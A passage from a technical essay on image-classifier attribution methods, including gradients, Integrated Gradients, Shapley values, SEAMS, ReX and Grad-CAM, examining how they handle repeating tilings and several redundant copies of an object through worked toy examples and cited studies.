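The first pixel is as bright as the third and fifth but gets zero attribution. The map is still faithful, because making the first pixel slightly brighter doesn't change the score. The unevenness comes from the classifier, whose score rises from 2 to 3 when the row shifts by one pixel to $(0,1,0,1,0,1)$.

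Zero-padding, which adds a black pixel at each end, makes the score 3 for both rows. But if the slope of $\max(0,\cdot)$ at zero counts as zero, as in most software, the gradient is now $(+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,0)$ for the original row and $(-1,+1,-1,+1,-1,+1)$ for the shifted row. So an image and its shifted copy can have the same score but maps that do not match.

Stride causes a different problem. With wrap-around and a stride of three, the score compares only pixel 1 with pixel 2 and pixel 4 with pixel 5, and the gradient is $(0,0,0,-1,+1,0)$. On a longer row these six values would repeat, so a pattern with a period of two would have a map with a period of six. A stride of two preserves the period, but the comparisons include either every increase or none, depending on where they start.

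In general, a network with a total stride of $d$ can at best guarantee a map that repeats at the least common multiple of $d$ and the pattern's period. Many standard CNNs have a total stride of 32. This matches the 32-pixel tiles of the constructed example, but with 20-pixel tiles the map might repeat only every 160 pixels.

In the six-pixel row, the border affects only the outermost pixels. In a deep network, each layer of filtering carries the effect further inwards, so it may reach tiles far from the edge. A picture that cuts off its last tiles has no exact wrap-around period. For such pictures, and for photographs of fences or fabrics, we can expect the map to repeat only approximately, and only away from the edges.

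### Measuring how well maps follow the image

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned the requirement into a test. Let $G$ be a set of transformations that do not change the classifier's output, and let $e(x)$ be the explanation for image $x$. The explanation is invariant if $e(gx)=e(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$, and equivariant if $e(gx)=g\,e(x)$. Attribution maps should be equivariant. Other kinds of explanation should be invariant, such as a list of the training images that most influenced a decision. Two metrics measure how close a method comes:

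$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[e(gx),\,e(x)\big]\qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big]$$

For attribution maps, $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps differ only in their overall scale. The equivariance of the gradient, averaged over all six shifts of the row above, is 1 with wrap-around and about 0.74 with neither wrap-around nor padding.

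Crabbé and van der Schaar tested a dozen explanation methods on classifiers of heartbeats, molecules, 3D objects, film reviews and small images of clothes. All the classifiers were exactly invariant to the transformations tested. The networks for heartbeats and clothes used circular padding, which treats the input as wrapping around, and a stride of one, and they averaged each feature map over all positions before the final layers.

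Crabbé and van der Schaar also proved that Integrated Gradients and occlusion are equivariant on such classifiers if the baseline is invariant, and their experimental results matched. Two attribution methods were consistently not equivariant: Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines, and Feature Permutation, which replaces features with randomly chosen values. In five examples of Gradient SHAP on pictures of clothes, shifting the picture hardly changed the prediction, but the similarity between the new map and the shifted original map was only 0.06 to 0.21. These examples illustrate failures, so they are probably worse than average.

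The results are more worrying for classifiers that are only approximately invariant. Two networks for colour photographs were designed to strongly favour invariance to rotations and reflections without enforcing it. On photographs from a different collection, the average equivariance was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.85 for DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal values with those for a baseline) and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. Integrated Gradients would reach 1 on an exactly invariant network, but here it was only slightly ahead of a method without that guarantee. During training, the predictions remained almost invariant while the gradients lost their equivariance. The same happened in networks that had a separate weight for each position but were trained on randomly shifted images.

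A small change to a classifier's score function can change its gradient a lot. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000\,x_1)$ changes the score by at most 0.01 but can change the gradient at the first pixel by as much as 10. So an uneven gradient map of a tiling is weak evidence that any particular tile matters much to the decision.

Occlusion is safer in this respect. If shifting an image never changes the score by more than $\varepsilon$, the occlusion values of neighbouring tiles also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because covering one tile produces a shifted copy of the image produced by covering the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar left occlusion out of the photograph experiments because covering every pixel in turn takes too many runs of the network, but covering 64 tiles takes only 64 runs. The guarantee is of little use if removing one of many copies barely lowers the score, because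 the differences between tiles may then be as large as the values themselves.

Several papers from 2026 build on equivariance. *HiLRP* (2026) presents a method for vision transformers and tests how consistent its maps remain when the image moves. The test used Swin-T, a network that computes attention within small windows. When the image moved by a whole number of windows, the network's computation did not shift exactly with it (the error was about 0.07). The rank correlation between the realigned maps was about 0.90 for HiLRP, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. A high correlation alone would not show that the maps depend on the network, because an edge detector's output also shifts with the image. But HiLRP's consistency fell as the error in the network's computation grew, which is some evidence that its maps do depend on the network.

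Other work aims to make the maps more equivariant. *DAVE* and *Playing the network backward* (2026) average the maps of many slightly transformed copies of an image, after moving each map back into place. This can suppress artefacts of a transformer's patch grid. *Playing the network backward* uses 50 copies, with shifts of up to 5% of the image. In a 256-pixel image, that is about 13 pixels, less than half a 32-pixel tile, so the averaging would blur details within tiles but do little to reduce differences between tiles. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead trains the classifier so that its maps transform with the image. This may well produce a better classifier, but equivariance is then less useful as an independent check, because the classifier was trained for it.

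### What a repeating map leaves out

A map can repeat perfectly and still give little information about the rule behind the decision. For $x=(1,0,1,0,1,0)$, the wrap-around score from the six-pixel row and a second score, $L(x)=x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4+x_5-x_6$, both equal 3 and have the gradient $(+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,-1)$. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and occlusion with black pixels all give the same map, $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$, for both scores. But the original score depends on differences between neighbours, wherever they are, while $L$ depends on which fixed positions are bright. Shifting the row by one pixel therefore leaves the original score at 3 and changes $L$ to $-3$.

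Scores for single pixels cannot express relations between pixels, such as the symmetries that define a wallpaper group. A simple example of a relation is exclusive-or (XOR), $a+b-2ab$, which is true if exactly one of two features is present. When both are present, it equals 0 and its gradient is $(-1,-1)$. The function $1-ab$, which is true unless both are present, has the same value and gradient there. Shapley values with a baseline of zeros distinguish the two functions at this input, but they give both XOR features a score of zero even though the output depends on both.

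Liu, Zeng and Gifford (2019) demonstrated this problem with trained networks in *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks*. They generated 100,000 DNA sequences containing short patterns at random positions. A sequence was labeled positive only if it contained CAGGTC and either GCTCAT or CGCTTG, but not both. They added 20,000 random sequences and trained a network on 80% of the data. On the test data, the network almost always scored positive sequences above negative ones (an AUC of 0.985, where 1 is perfect).

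They then examined a sequence with all three patterns, which the network correctly classified as negative. Each of three attribution methods gave all three patterns scores of the same sign, which made the XOR relation look like a requirement for all three. DeepLIFT's scores were positive, although having both GCTCAT and CGCTTG is what makes the sequence negative. The two gradient-based methods gave negative scores even to CAGGTC, which every positive sequence contains. In a positive sequence, the maps highlighted the two patterns present but could not show that adding the third would reverse the decision.

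Finnegan and Song (2017), in *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, used an even simpler XOR rule on pairs of DNA letters. They obtained 30 networks that classified all 16 possible pairs correctly, but the signs of the attribution scores differed between networks. As an alternative to scoring letters, they sampled other inputs that produce nearly the same values in the network's second-to-last layer. For the pair GG, the samples were mostly GG and CG, which reveals the part of the rule that says the first letter must not be A or T when the second is G. Such samples can show a relation between letters, but someone has to work out what the samples have in common.

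This approach also helped with a periodic signal. Finnegan and Song trained a network to recognise where DNA winds around proteins, which partly depends on certain letters recurring about every 10 positions. They used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly each kind of explanation oscillated at each period, averaged over 2,500 sequences. The letter frequencies at each position in the sampled sequences showed the 10-letter period more clearly than DeepLIFT or gradient scores did. However, on another of their networks, sampling took about three minutes per sequence, while each of the other methods took less than a millisecond.

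### Scoring frequencies instead of pixels

If the important feature is a period, a more direct approach is to score periods. For example, a Fourier transform splits the six-pixel row into a constant brightness of 0.5 and 0.5 times the alternating wave $(+1,-1,+1,-1,+1,-1)$. These two numbers describe the whole row, and the wrap-around score depends only on the size of the wave.

de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, calculated Shapley values for frequencies. To measure what a set of frequencies contributes, they kept those frequencies from the image, took the others from a different image in the data set, converted the mixture back to pixels and ran the classifier. They grouped frequencies into bands to keep the number of combinations manageable, and estimated the values from 10,000 random samples.

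For a network trained to distinguish 47 kinds of texture, Integrated Gradients maps of images labelled "banded" and "woven" gave little idea whether the network was using colours, shapes or textures. The frequency scores for these images had clear peaks at high frequencies that matched their regular patterns. Scores for images labelled "spiralled", "perforated" and "stratified" also showed dependence on particular high frequencies.

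This is easier to read, but the evidence has limits. The network's first guess was right only 53.5% of the time, so it is not a highly accurate classifier. The peaks may also partly reflect the images themselves, because a woven texture has much of its contrast at a few frequencies, and replacing those changes the picture more than replacing others. Running the same analysis on a network trained for a task where texture is irrelevant would help show how much of each peak comes from what the texture network learned.

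Later methods are faster or keep more information. In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adjust the image to reduce the network's error, then score each frequency by how closely the original and adjusted images match at that frequency. They argue that frequencies are better suited to removal experiments than pixels, because setting a frequency's strength to zero removes it, while blacking out a pixel leaves a black pixel in the image. They found that 4% of the frequencies in ImageNet photographs were enough for vision transformers to classify 80% of the images correctly.

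A small share of frequencies carries most of the contrast in a typical photograph, which makes that figure less surprising. Removing a wave is mathematically clean, but it changes the whole picture, and the result may look unlike anything in the training data.

Frequencies alone do not show where in the image the evidence is. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses wavelets, short waves that each belong to one place and one scale. For a picture of an elephant, the method shows that the network relies on the trunk and ears, and uses fine detail near the centre but not in the background. On standard tests, it matched or beat existing gradient-based methods. With repeated patterns, however, alignment matters again, because standard wavelets are spaced 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels apart, depending on scale. All of these spacings divide a 32-pixel tile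 evenly, but only 2 and 4 divide a 20-pixel one.

Some frequency methods only convert gradients from one form to another. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) studies networks that classify signals over time, and places a Fourier transform followed by its inverse in front of the network. The two cancel out, so the output stays the same, but gradients can be computed for each frequency. The method uses these gradients to locate recurring patterns that the network has learned. On artificial signals, it found the frequency bands built into them. On vibration data from damaged bearings, it found bands that include the frequencies engineers use to diagnose each fault. Because the relevant frequencies are known, these tests are a better check than the texture images allow.

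The gradient for a frequency is a weighted sum of the gradients for the individual pixels or time steps, so it contains no new information about the network, though it can make a periodic dependence much easier to see. The two scores for the six-pixel row still have identical gradients after the conversion. Replacing whole frequencies, as de Mijolla and colleagues did, is a different experiment from changing individual pixels and can reveal something new.

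Even then, frequency scores are a poor match for wallpaper groups. A p1 pattern and a p2 pattern with the same unit cell can contain waves of the same frequencies and strengths. The half-turn symmetry depends on how the waves line up. In the p2 pattern, every wave has a crest or a trough at a centre of rotation. One score per frequency cannot express this alignment, just as one score per pixel cannot express XOR. Funk and Liu's grey squares, which destroyed only the half-turns, test the half-turn symmetry more directly.

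## How attribution methods divide credit among identical copies

Scoring each region separately also causes problems when evidence is redundant, such as when an image contains several copies of an object and any one would be enough to classify it. Attribution methods differ widely in how they treat such copies, even when the classifier is simple enough to write in one line.

### Four copies, any one of which is enough

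Let $x_1,\dots,x_4$ be 1 for each copy that is present and 0 for each that is absent, and let the score be

$$S(x)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$$

One copy raises the score to 1, and further copies add nothing. The image contains all four, and the baseline is all zeros.

When an image contains four identical copies of a pattern, and each adds 1 to a sum that the classifier caps at 1 to get its score, the gradient is zero for every copy. The sum is 4, so a slight change to any copy leaves the score at 1. This effect, called saturation, makes all the evidence look irrelevant. Occlusion has the same problem, because removing one copy reduces the sum to 3 and the score is still 1.

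Integrated Gradients gives each copy 1/4. On the line from the baseline to the image, every copy has the value $\alpha$, so the sum is $4\alpha$. The score's slope with respect to each copy is 1 until $\alpha=1/4$ and 0 after that, so its average along the line is 1/4. Shapley values are also 1/4 each, because the first copy to appear raises the score from 0 to 1 and each copy comes first in a quarter of the orders. An optimised mask keeps only one copy, and any of the four is an equally good choice.

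*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) explains that DeepLIFT can pass credit back even where the gradient is zero, because it works with differences from a reference. Here the sum differs from its baseline value by 4 and the score by 1, so DeepLIFT also gives each copy a quarter of its own difference.

These results are all calculated correctly, but Integrated Gradients can go wrong in practice when there are many copies. With 64 tiles, each tile's correct share is 1/64, and the slope is positive only on the first 1/64 of the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, says it takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. If the software divides the line into 20 equal steps and computes the gradient in the middle of each, the first point is 2.5% of the way along, where the sum has already reached 1.6, so every gradient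 is zero and the map is blank. Checking completeness reveals the error, because the shares add up to 0 instead of 1.

### When one copy is slightly stronger

Copies in photographs are never exactly equal. Suppose copy 1 has the value 1.01, the others have 1, and the score is the largest value:

$$S(x)=\max(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$$

Many networks contain steps like this in their pooling layers.

The gradient is now $(1,0,0,0)$. Copy 1 has the largest value at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients also gives it the entire score of 1.01. Shapley values are 0.26 for copy 1 and 0.25 for each of the others. The first copy added raises the score to at least 1, and each copy is equally likely to be first, so each gets 0.25. Copy 1 gets another 0.01 because only it can raise the score to 1.01.

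A 1% difference in strength therefore determines which copy gets all the credit. If copy 2's strength rises to 1.02, the credit moves to copy 2, although the score hardly changes. This doesn't violate the symmetry requirement, which covers only features with identical values and identical baselines, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out.

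If all four copies are exactly equal, the maximum has no gradient, and the software's convention determines whether the credit is split among the copies or all goes to the first. The rule that an invariant classifier's gradient map of a tiling repeats does not apply here, because it assumes that the score has a gradient. A classifier that treats all the tiles alike can therefore produce a map with one bright tile.

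Neither division is clearly better. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* discusses a similar case, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally, and the paper describes a preference for either as somewhat subjective. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) reports a study in which people divided credit among three men in a story, who earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with DeepLIFT.

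This shows that Shapley values are more plausible in such cases, but not that they are more faithful. Integrated Gradients correctly describes the effect of fading all the copies together, while Shapley values correctly describe the effect of adding whole copies one by one. Shapley values are more relevant to a viewer who wonders what would happen without some of the chainsaws on a lawn.

### When the copies add up

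If the score is the plain sum $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4$, with all four copies equal to 1, the methods agree. The gradient is 1 for each copy, removing a copy lowers the score by 1, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also give each copy 1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) states that, for a linear model with a baseline of zero, occlusion, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values.

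| Method | Any one copy is enough | Largest copy counts (copy 1 slightly stronger) | Copies add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Removing one copy | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1.01, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Smallest region that preserves the score | any one copy | copy 1 | all four copies |

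The last row changes if the region only has to preserve the label. For example, if the classifier assigns the class whenever the sum is above a cut-off of 2.5, three copies are enough. In the middle column, any one copy is enough unless the cut-off lies between 1 and 1.01.

Whether copies are redundant can also depend on which output we explain. Suppose the log-odds of the class, the network's score before it becomes a probability, are $-5$ plus 10 for each copy. One copy gives log-odds of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. Three copies give 25 and four give 35, and both probabilities are within two billionths of a percentage point of 100%. Removing one of four copies therefore lowers the log-odds by 10 but barely changes the probability, so the copies look redundant only if we explain the probability.

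Effects that add up may be common inside neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that when several parts of a network push towards the same result, each usually makes a measurable contribution. This suggests checking the log-odds as well as the probability before concluding that a copy makes no difference.

### Causal overdetermination

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem as causal overdetermination, in which an event has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the standard example, all the soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at once, and any one shot would have killed him. He would still have died if any one soldier had not fired, yet it would be absurd to conclude that no shot caused his death.

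Occlusion leads to this conclusion about the four copies. Mueller argues that experiments that remove one component of a neural network at a time systematically miss redundant causes. The same logic applies to parts of an image.

White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, developed a method called CLEAR Image that reports such cases. It starts with an image and a generated version of it that belongs to another class, such as a diseased chest X-ray and a healthy-looking counterpart. The method divides both into the same segments, creates many mixtures of the two and runs the classifier on each. It then fits an equation to the resulting probabilities of disease:

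$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=b+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ comes from the diseased image and 0 if it comes from the healthy image. A segment is a sufficient cause if adding it alone to the healthy image raises $p$ above 99%, which requires $z>4.6$.

In one of the X-rays, $b=-4.9$, so the healthy version has about a 1% probability of the diagnosis. Segment 9 has a weight of 11.7, which raises $z$ to 6.8, enough by itself for the diagnosis. Segment 11 is also enough by itself, so CLEAR Image reports overdetermination. To reverse the diagnosis, segments 4, 9, 11 and 12 must all change to their healthy versions. The equation predicts a probability of 0.08 after that change, and the classifier's actual output was 0.09.

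The equation can describe redundancy because its curve levels off. LIME, a popular method that also hides random sets of segments, instead fits a linear model in which each segment always adds the same amount. White and colleagues point out that this is wrong for overdetermined cases. In the four-copy example, 15 of the 16 possible combinations have a score of 1. A linear fit that weights all combinations equally gives each copy 1/8 and predicts a score of 0.69 for an image with no copies at all. (LIME itself gives more weight to combinations that resemble the original image.)

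White and colleagues also tested partial redundancy, using artificial images with a known rule. An image counted as diseased if it contained a square and either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. For an image with all three features, the fitted equation correctly showed that the square was necessary and that either of the other two was enough to complete the diagnosis.

On real X-rays of fluid around the lungs, CLEAR Image detected overdetermination in 17% of cases. This may be an undercount, because by default the method considers only single segments as sufficient causes, so it would miss a case where either of two pairs of segments is enough. The figure also depends on the 99% threshold and on how the method draws the segments.

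Another result shows how little we can learn from changing one segment at a time. A single change reversed the diagnosis in only 17% of the X-rays (the same as the previous figure by coincidence). Reversing it took two changes in 30%, three in 24% and four in 24%, and in the remaining 5% no combination of up to four changes reversed it. Not all of this is redundancy in the strict sense, since several segments may each contribute part of the evidence.

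### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

When one of four identical copies is enough for a classifier's decision, and only removing all four changes it, the explanation could be one copy or all four. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, consider an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. By their definition, each vote alone is an explanation of the victory. An earlier definition accepts only the three votes together, which they find unintuitive. They make the same point about a photograph of a cat, where the ears and nose may be enough for the label, but so may the tail and hind paws.

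Kelly and Chockler (2025) name both answers in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label when a mask covers everything else, where "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label. A complete explanation is a minimal set that does both.

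For the four-copy score, each copy is a sufficient explanation, but the only necessary or complete explanation is all four together. If the copies instead add up and the label requires a sum above 2.5, any three copies are sufficient. Any two form a necessary explanation, because removing them leaves a sum of 2. Any three are also complete, but they give a sum of 3 instead of the original 4. The fourth copy makes up this difference in confidence, and Kelly and Chockler call such pixels adjustment pixels.

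A sufficient explanation can preserve the label with much lower confidence than the full image. In one photograph, a network recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient explanation gave that label a confidence of only 0.04. Matching the original confidence required 82% of the image. Across three networks and several data sets, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image on average, while restoring the original confidence required about 53%. A small sufficient region is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the image hardly matters.

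Adding more of the original image does not always help either. A small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but when Kelly and Chockler restored at most 20 more, the label changed to a young newt. Two or three copies of a pattern may therefore not be enough for a label, even if one copy is and all four are.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool that uses sufficient explanations to score pixels. ReX approximates each pixel's responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the pixel. If we count each copy as one unit, all four copies have a responsibility of 1. Unlike Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, responsibility does not divide credit among the copies, so a copy's score does not shrink as the number of copies grows.

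For a photograph of a starfish, ReX produced a map with four peaks, and Chockler and colleagues extracted four regions from it, each enough on its own for the classifier to give the label. The map still did poorly on a common test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and gives better scores when confidence falls quickly. Average confidence during the deletion was 0.32 of the original, compared with 0.10 for a photograph of a bison with all the evidence in one place. The researchers attribute the difference to the image, since confidence can stay high until all four regions are gone. A bad result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a map when the image contains several copies of a pattern.

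### Why SEAMS marks one strawberry

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present an optimised-mask method called SEAMS. It adjusts a mask $M$ and a budget $\alpha$, which limits how much of the image the mask can keep, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g\big(A(\tilde x)\big)-g(x)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of a class, and $\tilde x$ is the masked image. The function $A$ applies random crops, rotations and similar changes, and the first term averages over them. The second term penalizes keeping pixels, with $\lambda=2$. SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mixture of a heavily blurred and a heavily distorted version of the same image, rather than with black or grey.

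Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with DAVE, a gradient-based method for vision transformers, on fourteen ImageNet photographs that each show several instances of one object, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors. DAVE marked all the instances, while SEAMS marked only one or a few. The researchers argue that this is not a limitation, because SEAMS searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, and one instance is enough to do that.

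The formula supports this reply in the four-copy example. Suppose each copy covers 5% of the image, the filling contributes nothing, and the mask can only keep or drop whole copies. Each copy kept then adds a penalty of about $2\times0.05=0.1$. The total is 1 with no copies kept, 0.1 with one, and 0.4 with all four. The best mask therefore keeps one copy, and it would be wrong to call the other three missing.

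But SEAMS can also drop copies that are not redundant. Suppose the output is the average of the four copies, so each contributes a quarter. Keeping all four still gives a total of 0.4, but keeping three gives $0.25^2+0.3\approx0.36$. The best mask drops a copy that matters just as much as the others, because dropping it adds only about 0.06 to the total, less than the 0.1 penalty for keeping it. A dark copy in a SEAMS map may therefore be redundant, or it may contribute to the output but too little to offset that penalty.

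The filling is another reason for caution, because the blurred colours and positions of the other strawberries remain when SEAMS hides them. The network may be relying on these as well as on the one sharp strawberry. On ten test images, the average class probability was 0.93 with blurred filling but 0.68 with plain grey. For a picture of a spaniel, it was 0.93 with blurred filling and 0.34 with grey. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a mask is sufficient only together with the filling. To show that one strawberry is enough by itself, they would need a filling with no trace of the others.

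The choice of copy may also reveal little about the classifier. The random crops cut off objects near the edge more often than central ones, so SEAMS is probably more likely to pick a central copy when the copies are otherwise equal. Trędowicz and colleagues take the median of three masks for each image in their numerical tests, so if the three runs pick three different copies, the median is empty.

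Those tests show the difference between sufficient and necessary regions. When only the top 10% of pixels remained, one vision transformer gave the original class an average probability of 74% if SEAMS had chosen the pixels and 56% if DAVE had. In the test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, SEAMS came fourth out of ten methods. This may be because evidence outside the mask still supports the label. That is probably not the whole explanation, since DAVE did even worse despite marking every instance in the fourteen photographs.

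The reply of Trędowicz and colleagues is convincing for a reader who wants to know whether a small part of the image is enough for the label, but much less helpful for one who wants to know everything the classifier responds to. For example, a photograph of a horse may also contain a photographer's watermark, and either may be enough for the label "horse". A mask that keeps only the horse hides the watermark, a shortcut that would cause mistakes on other pictures. Similarly, a dark area in the map of a medical image doesn't mean the network ignored a lesion there.

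### Removing one copy, all copies, or all but one

A single bright copy may mean that the classifier depends on that copy, or that any copy is enough and the method picked one. The two possibilities predict different results when we remove copies:

| What the classifier depends on | Remove one copy | Remove all copies | Remove all but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something other than the copies | no change | no change | no change |
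| One particular copy | class lost only if it was that copy | class lost | class kept only if that copy remains |
| Any one copy | no change | class lost | class kept |
| The sum of four equal copies | score falls by a quarter | score falls to zero | a quarter of the score remains |
| At least two copies | no change | class lost | class lost |
| Every copy | class lost | class lost | class lost |

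Removing a single copy makes no difference in three cases: the classifier ignores the copies, needs any one of them, or needs at least two. Removing all the copies identifies the first case, and removing all but one separates the other two. Each copy must be tested both as the only one removed and as the only one left. With the original image and the image without copies, this takes $2n+2$ runs for $n$ copies, or 10 for four copies and 130 for 64 tiles.

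If one copy is not enough, the next step is to keep two, then three, varying which ones are kept. Two neighbouring copies may be enough when two distant ones are not, which would suggest that the classifier uses their arrangement. The ladybug example is a reason to check some of these intermediate cases even when one copy is enough.

The results also depend on what replaces a copy. White and colleagues warn that black patches can make an image unlike anything the classifier saw in training, while blurring may leave too much of the original. For objects on a lawn, filling the gap with grass is better, as is covering an equal area of empty lawn as a control. Mueller recommends adding components as well as removing them. For images, this would mean pasting one copy into a scene that has none, to help show whether the copy is enough without its original surroundings.

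Tilings are harder to test because they have no background to fill the gap left by a removed tile. Filling it with grey adds new edges and breaks the period. A single tile surrounded by grey has no period, so a classifier that correctly compares neighbouring tiles should no longer recognise the class. For symmetry labels, the smallest fair test therefore keeps a block of several tiles. If any such block preserves the label, wherever it lies, an attribution map with one bright tile is misleading about where the evidence is. A bright upper-left tile is faithful if the label survives only when the block includes that tile.

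## Class activation maps when the same object appears several times

Class activation maps score positions in the network's last feature maps instead of pixels, so they divide credit differently from pixel-level methods. An averaging step can make one instance of an object look much fainter than another that matters just as much. The same step can also cause the map to highlight an instance that has no effect on the decision.

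### How Grad-CAM computes its map

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method of that name for many types of CNN. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the feature map. Grad-CAM computes

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The first formula takes the gradient with respect to the feature map's values instead of the pixels. Averaging this gradient over all positions gives a single weight $w_k$ for the feature map. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero because they count against the class. Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring positions. Software usually also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

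*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical example to show how class activation maps can go wrong when an object appears several times. In a smaller version of that example, each feature map has 16 positions, and two instances of an object activate different feature maps because they face different ways. The first activates its map at 8 positions and the second at only 2. Active values are 1, and the gradient is 1 at active positions and 0 elsewhere.

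The weights are then $8/16=0.5$ and $2/16=0.125$, so the second instance appears a quarter as bright as the first. It is fainter only because it covers less of the grid, since a small change at any of its positions would affect the score as much as the same change at one of the first instance's positions.

Exact copies don't have this problem if the same feature map detects them. Suppose two copies each excite the same feature map at 5 positions. The map's weight is $10/16=0.625$, and both copies appear with that brightness in the result. Grad-CAM can therefore produce a single bright tile in a tiling only if the feature maps differ from tile to tile, for example because of padding or stride.

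The example also depends on the gradient being zero wherever a feature map is inactive, which is not true of many networks. ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions and passes the averages to one fully connected layer, so the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map, active or not. The map's weight therefore doesn't depend on how many positions the object activates. If the two features in the example are equally important to the network, both instances appear equally bright.

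### Does Grad-CAM++ fix the faint instances?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted both instances in their example to have the same weight. They replaced the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),\qquad Y_c=e^{S_c}$$

Dividing by the sum of the gradients would achieve this, since both weights would be 1. But the formula that they derive for the coefficients is different. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify it to

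$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+\dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\displaystyle\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

where the gradient is not zero, and $\alpha^k_{ij}=0$ where it is.

In the example, the coefficients are $1/(2+8)=0.1$ for the larger instance and $1/(2+2)=0.25$ for the smaller. Apart from a common factor that rescaling the map removes, the weights are $8\times0.1=0.8$ and $2\times0.25=0.5$. The larger instance is now only 1.6 times as bright as the smaller one.

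This improvement depends on the gradients being large. If they are 0.01 instead of 1, the coefficients are about 0.48 and 0.50, and the larger instance is again 3.9 times as bright. Lerma and Lucas found that small gradients are typical. When they ran 10,000 photographs through VGG-16, a widely used CNN, most coefficients were close to 1/2. A few were enormous, with extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000, because the denominator can come close to zero.

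Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x=x^2$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held constant, which gives $\alpha=2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha=x$.

If the coefficients are nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out. Lerma and Lucas tested this on 4,219 photographs by multiplying each one by its map, which darkens the low-scoring regions, and measuring the network's confidence on the resulting image. Confidence was typically 24 to 27% higher with Grad-CAM++ maps than with Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM without the negative gradients gave most of that gain, 16 to 25%.

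Leaving out negative gradients can make a map more plausible but less faithful. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a feature map with a weight of 1 has the value 1 at both. Another feature map, which counts against the class with a weight of −0.8, has the value 1 at the second dog only. Grad-CAM gives the dogs 1 and 0.2, while the version with only positive gradients gives both of them 1. If the network averages over positions, as ResNet-50 does, the Grad-CAM map is right, because the second dog adds only a fifth as much to the score as the first, though most viewers would prefer the other map.

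### Evidence on multiple instances

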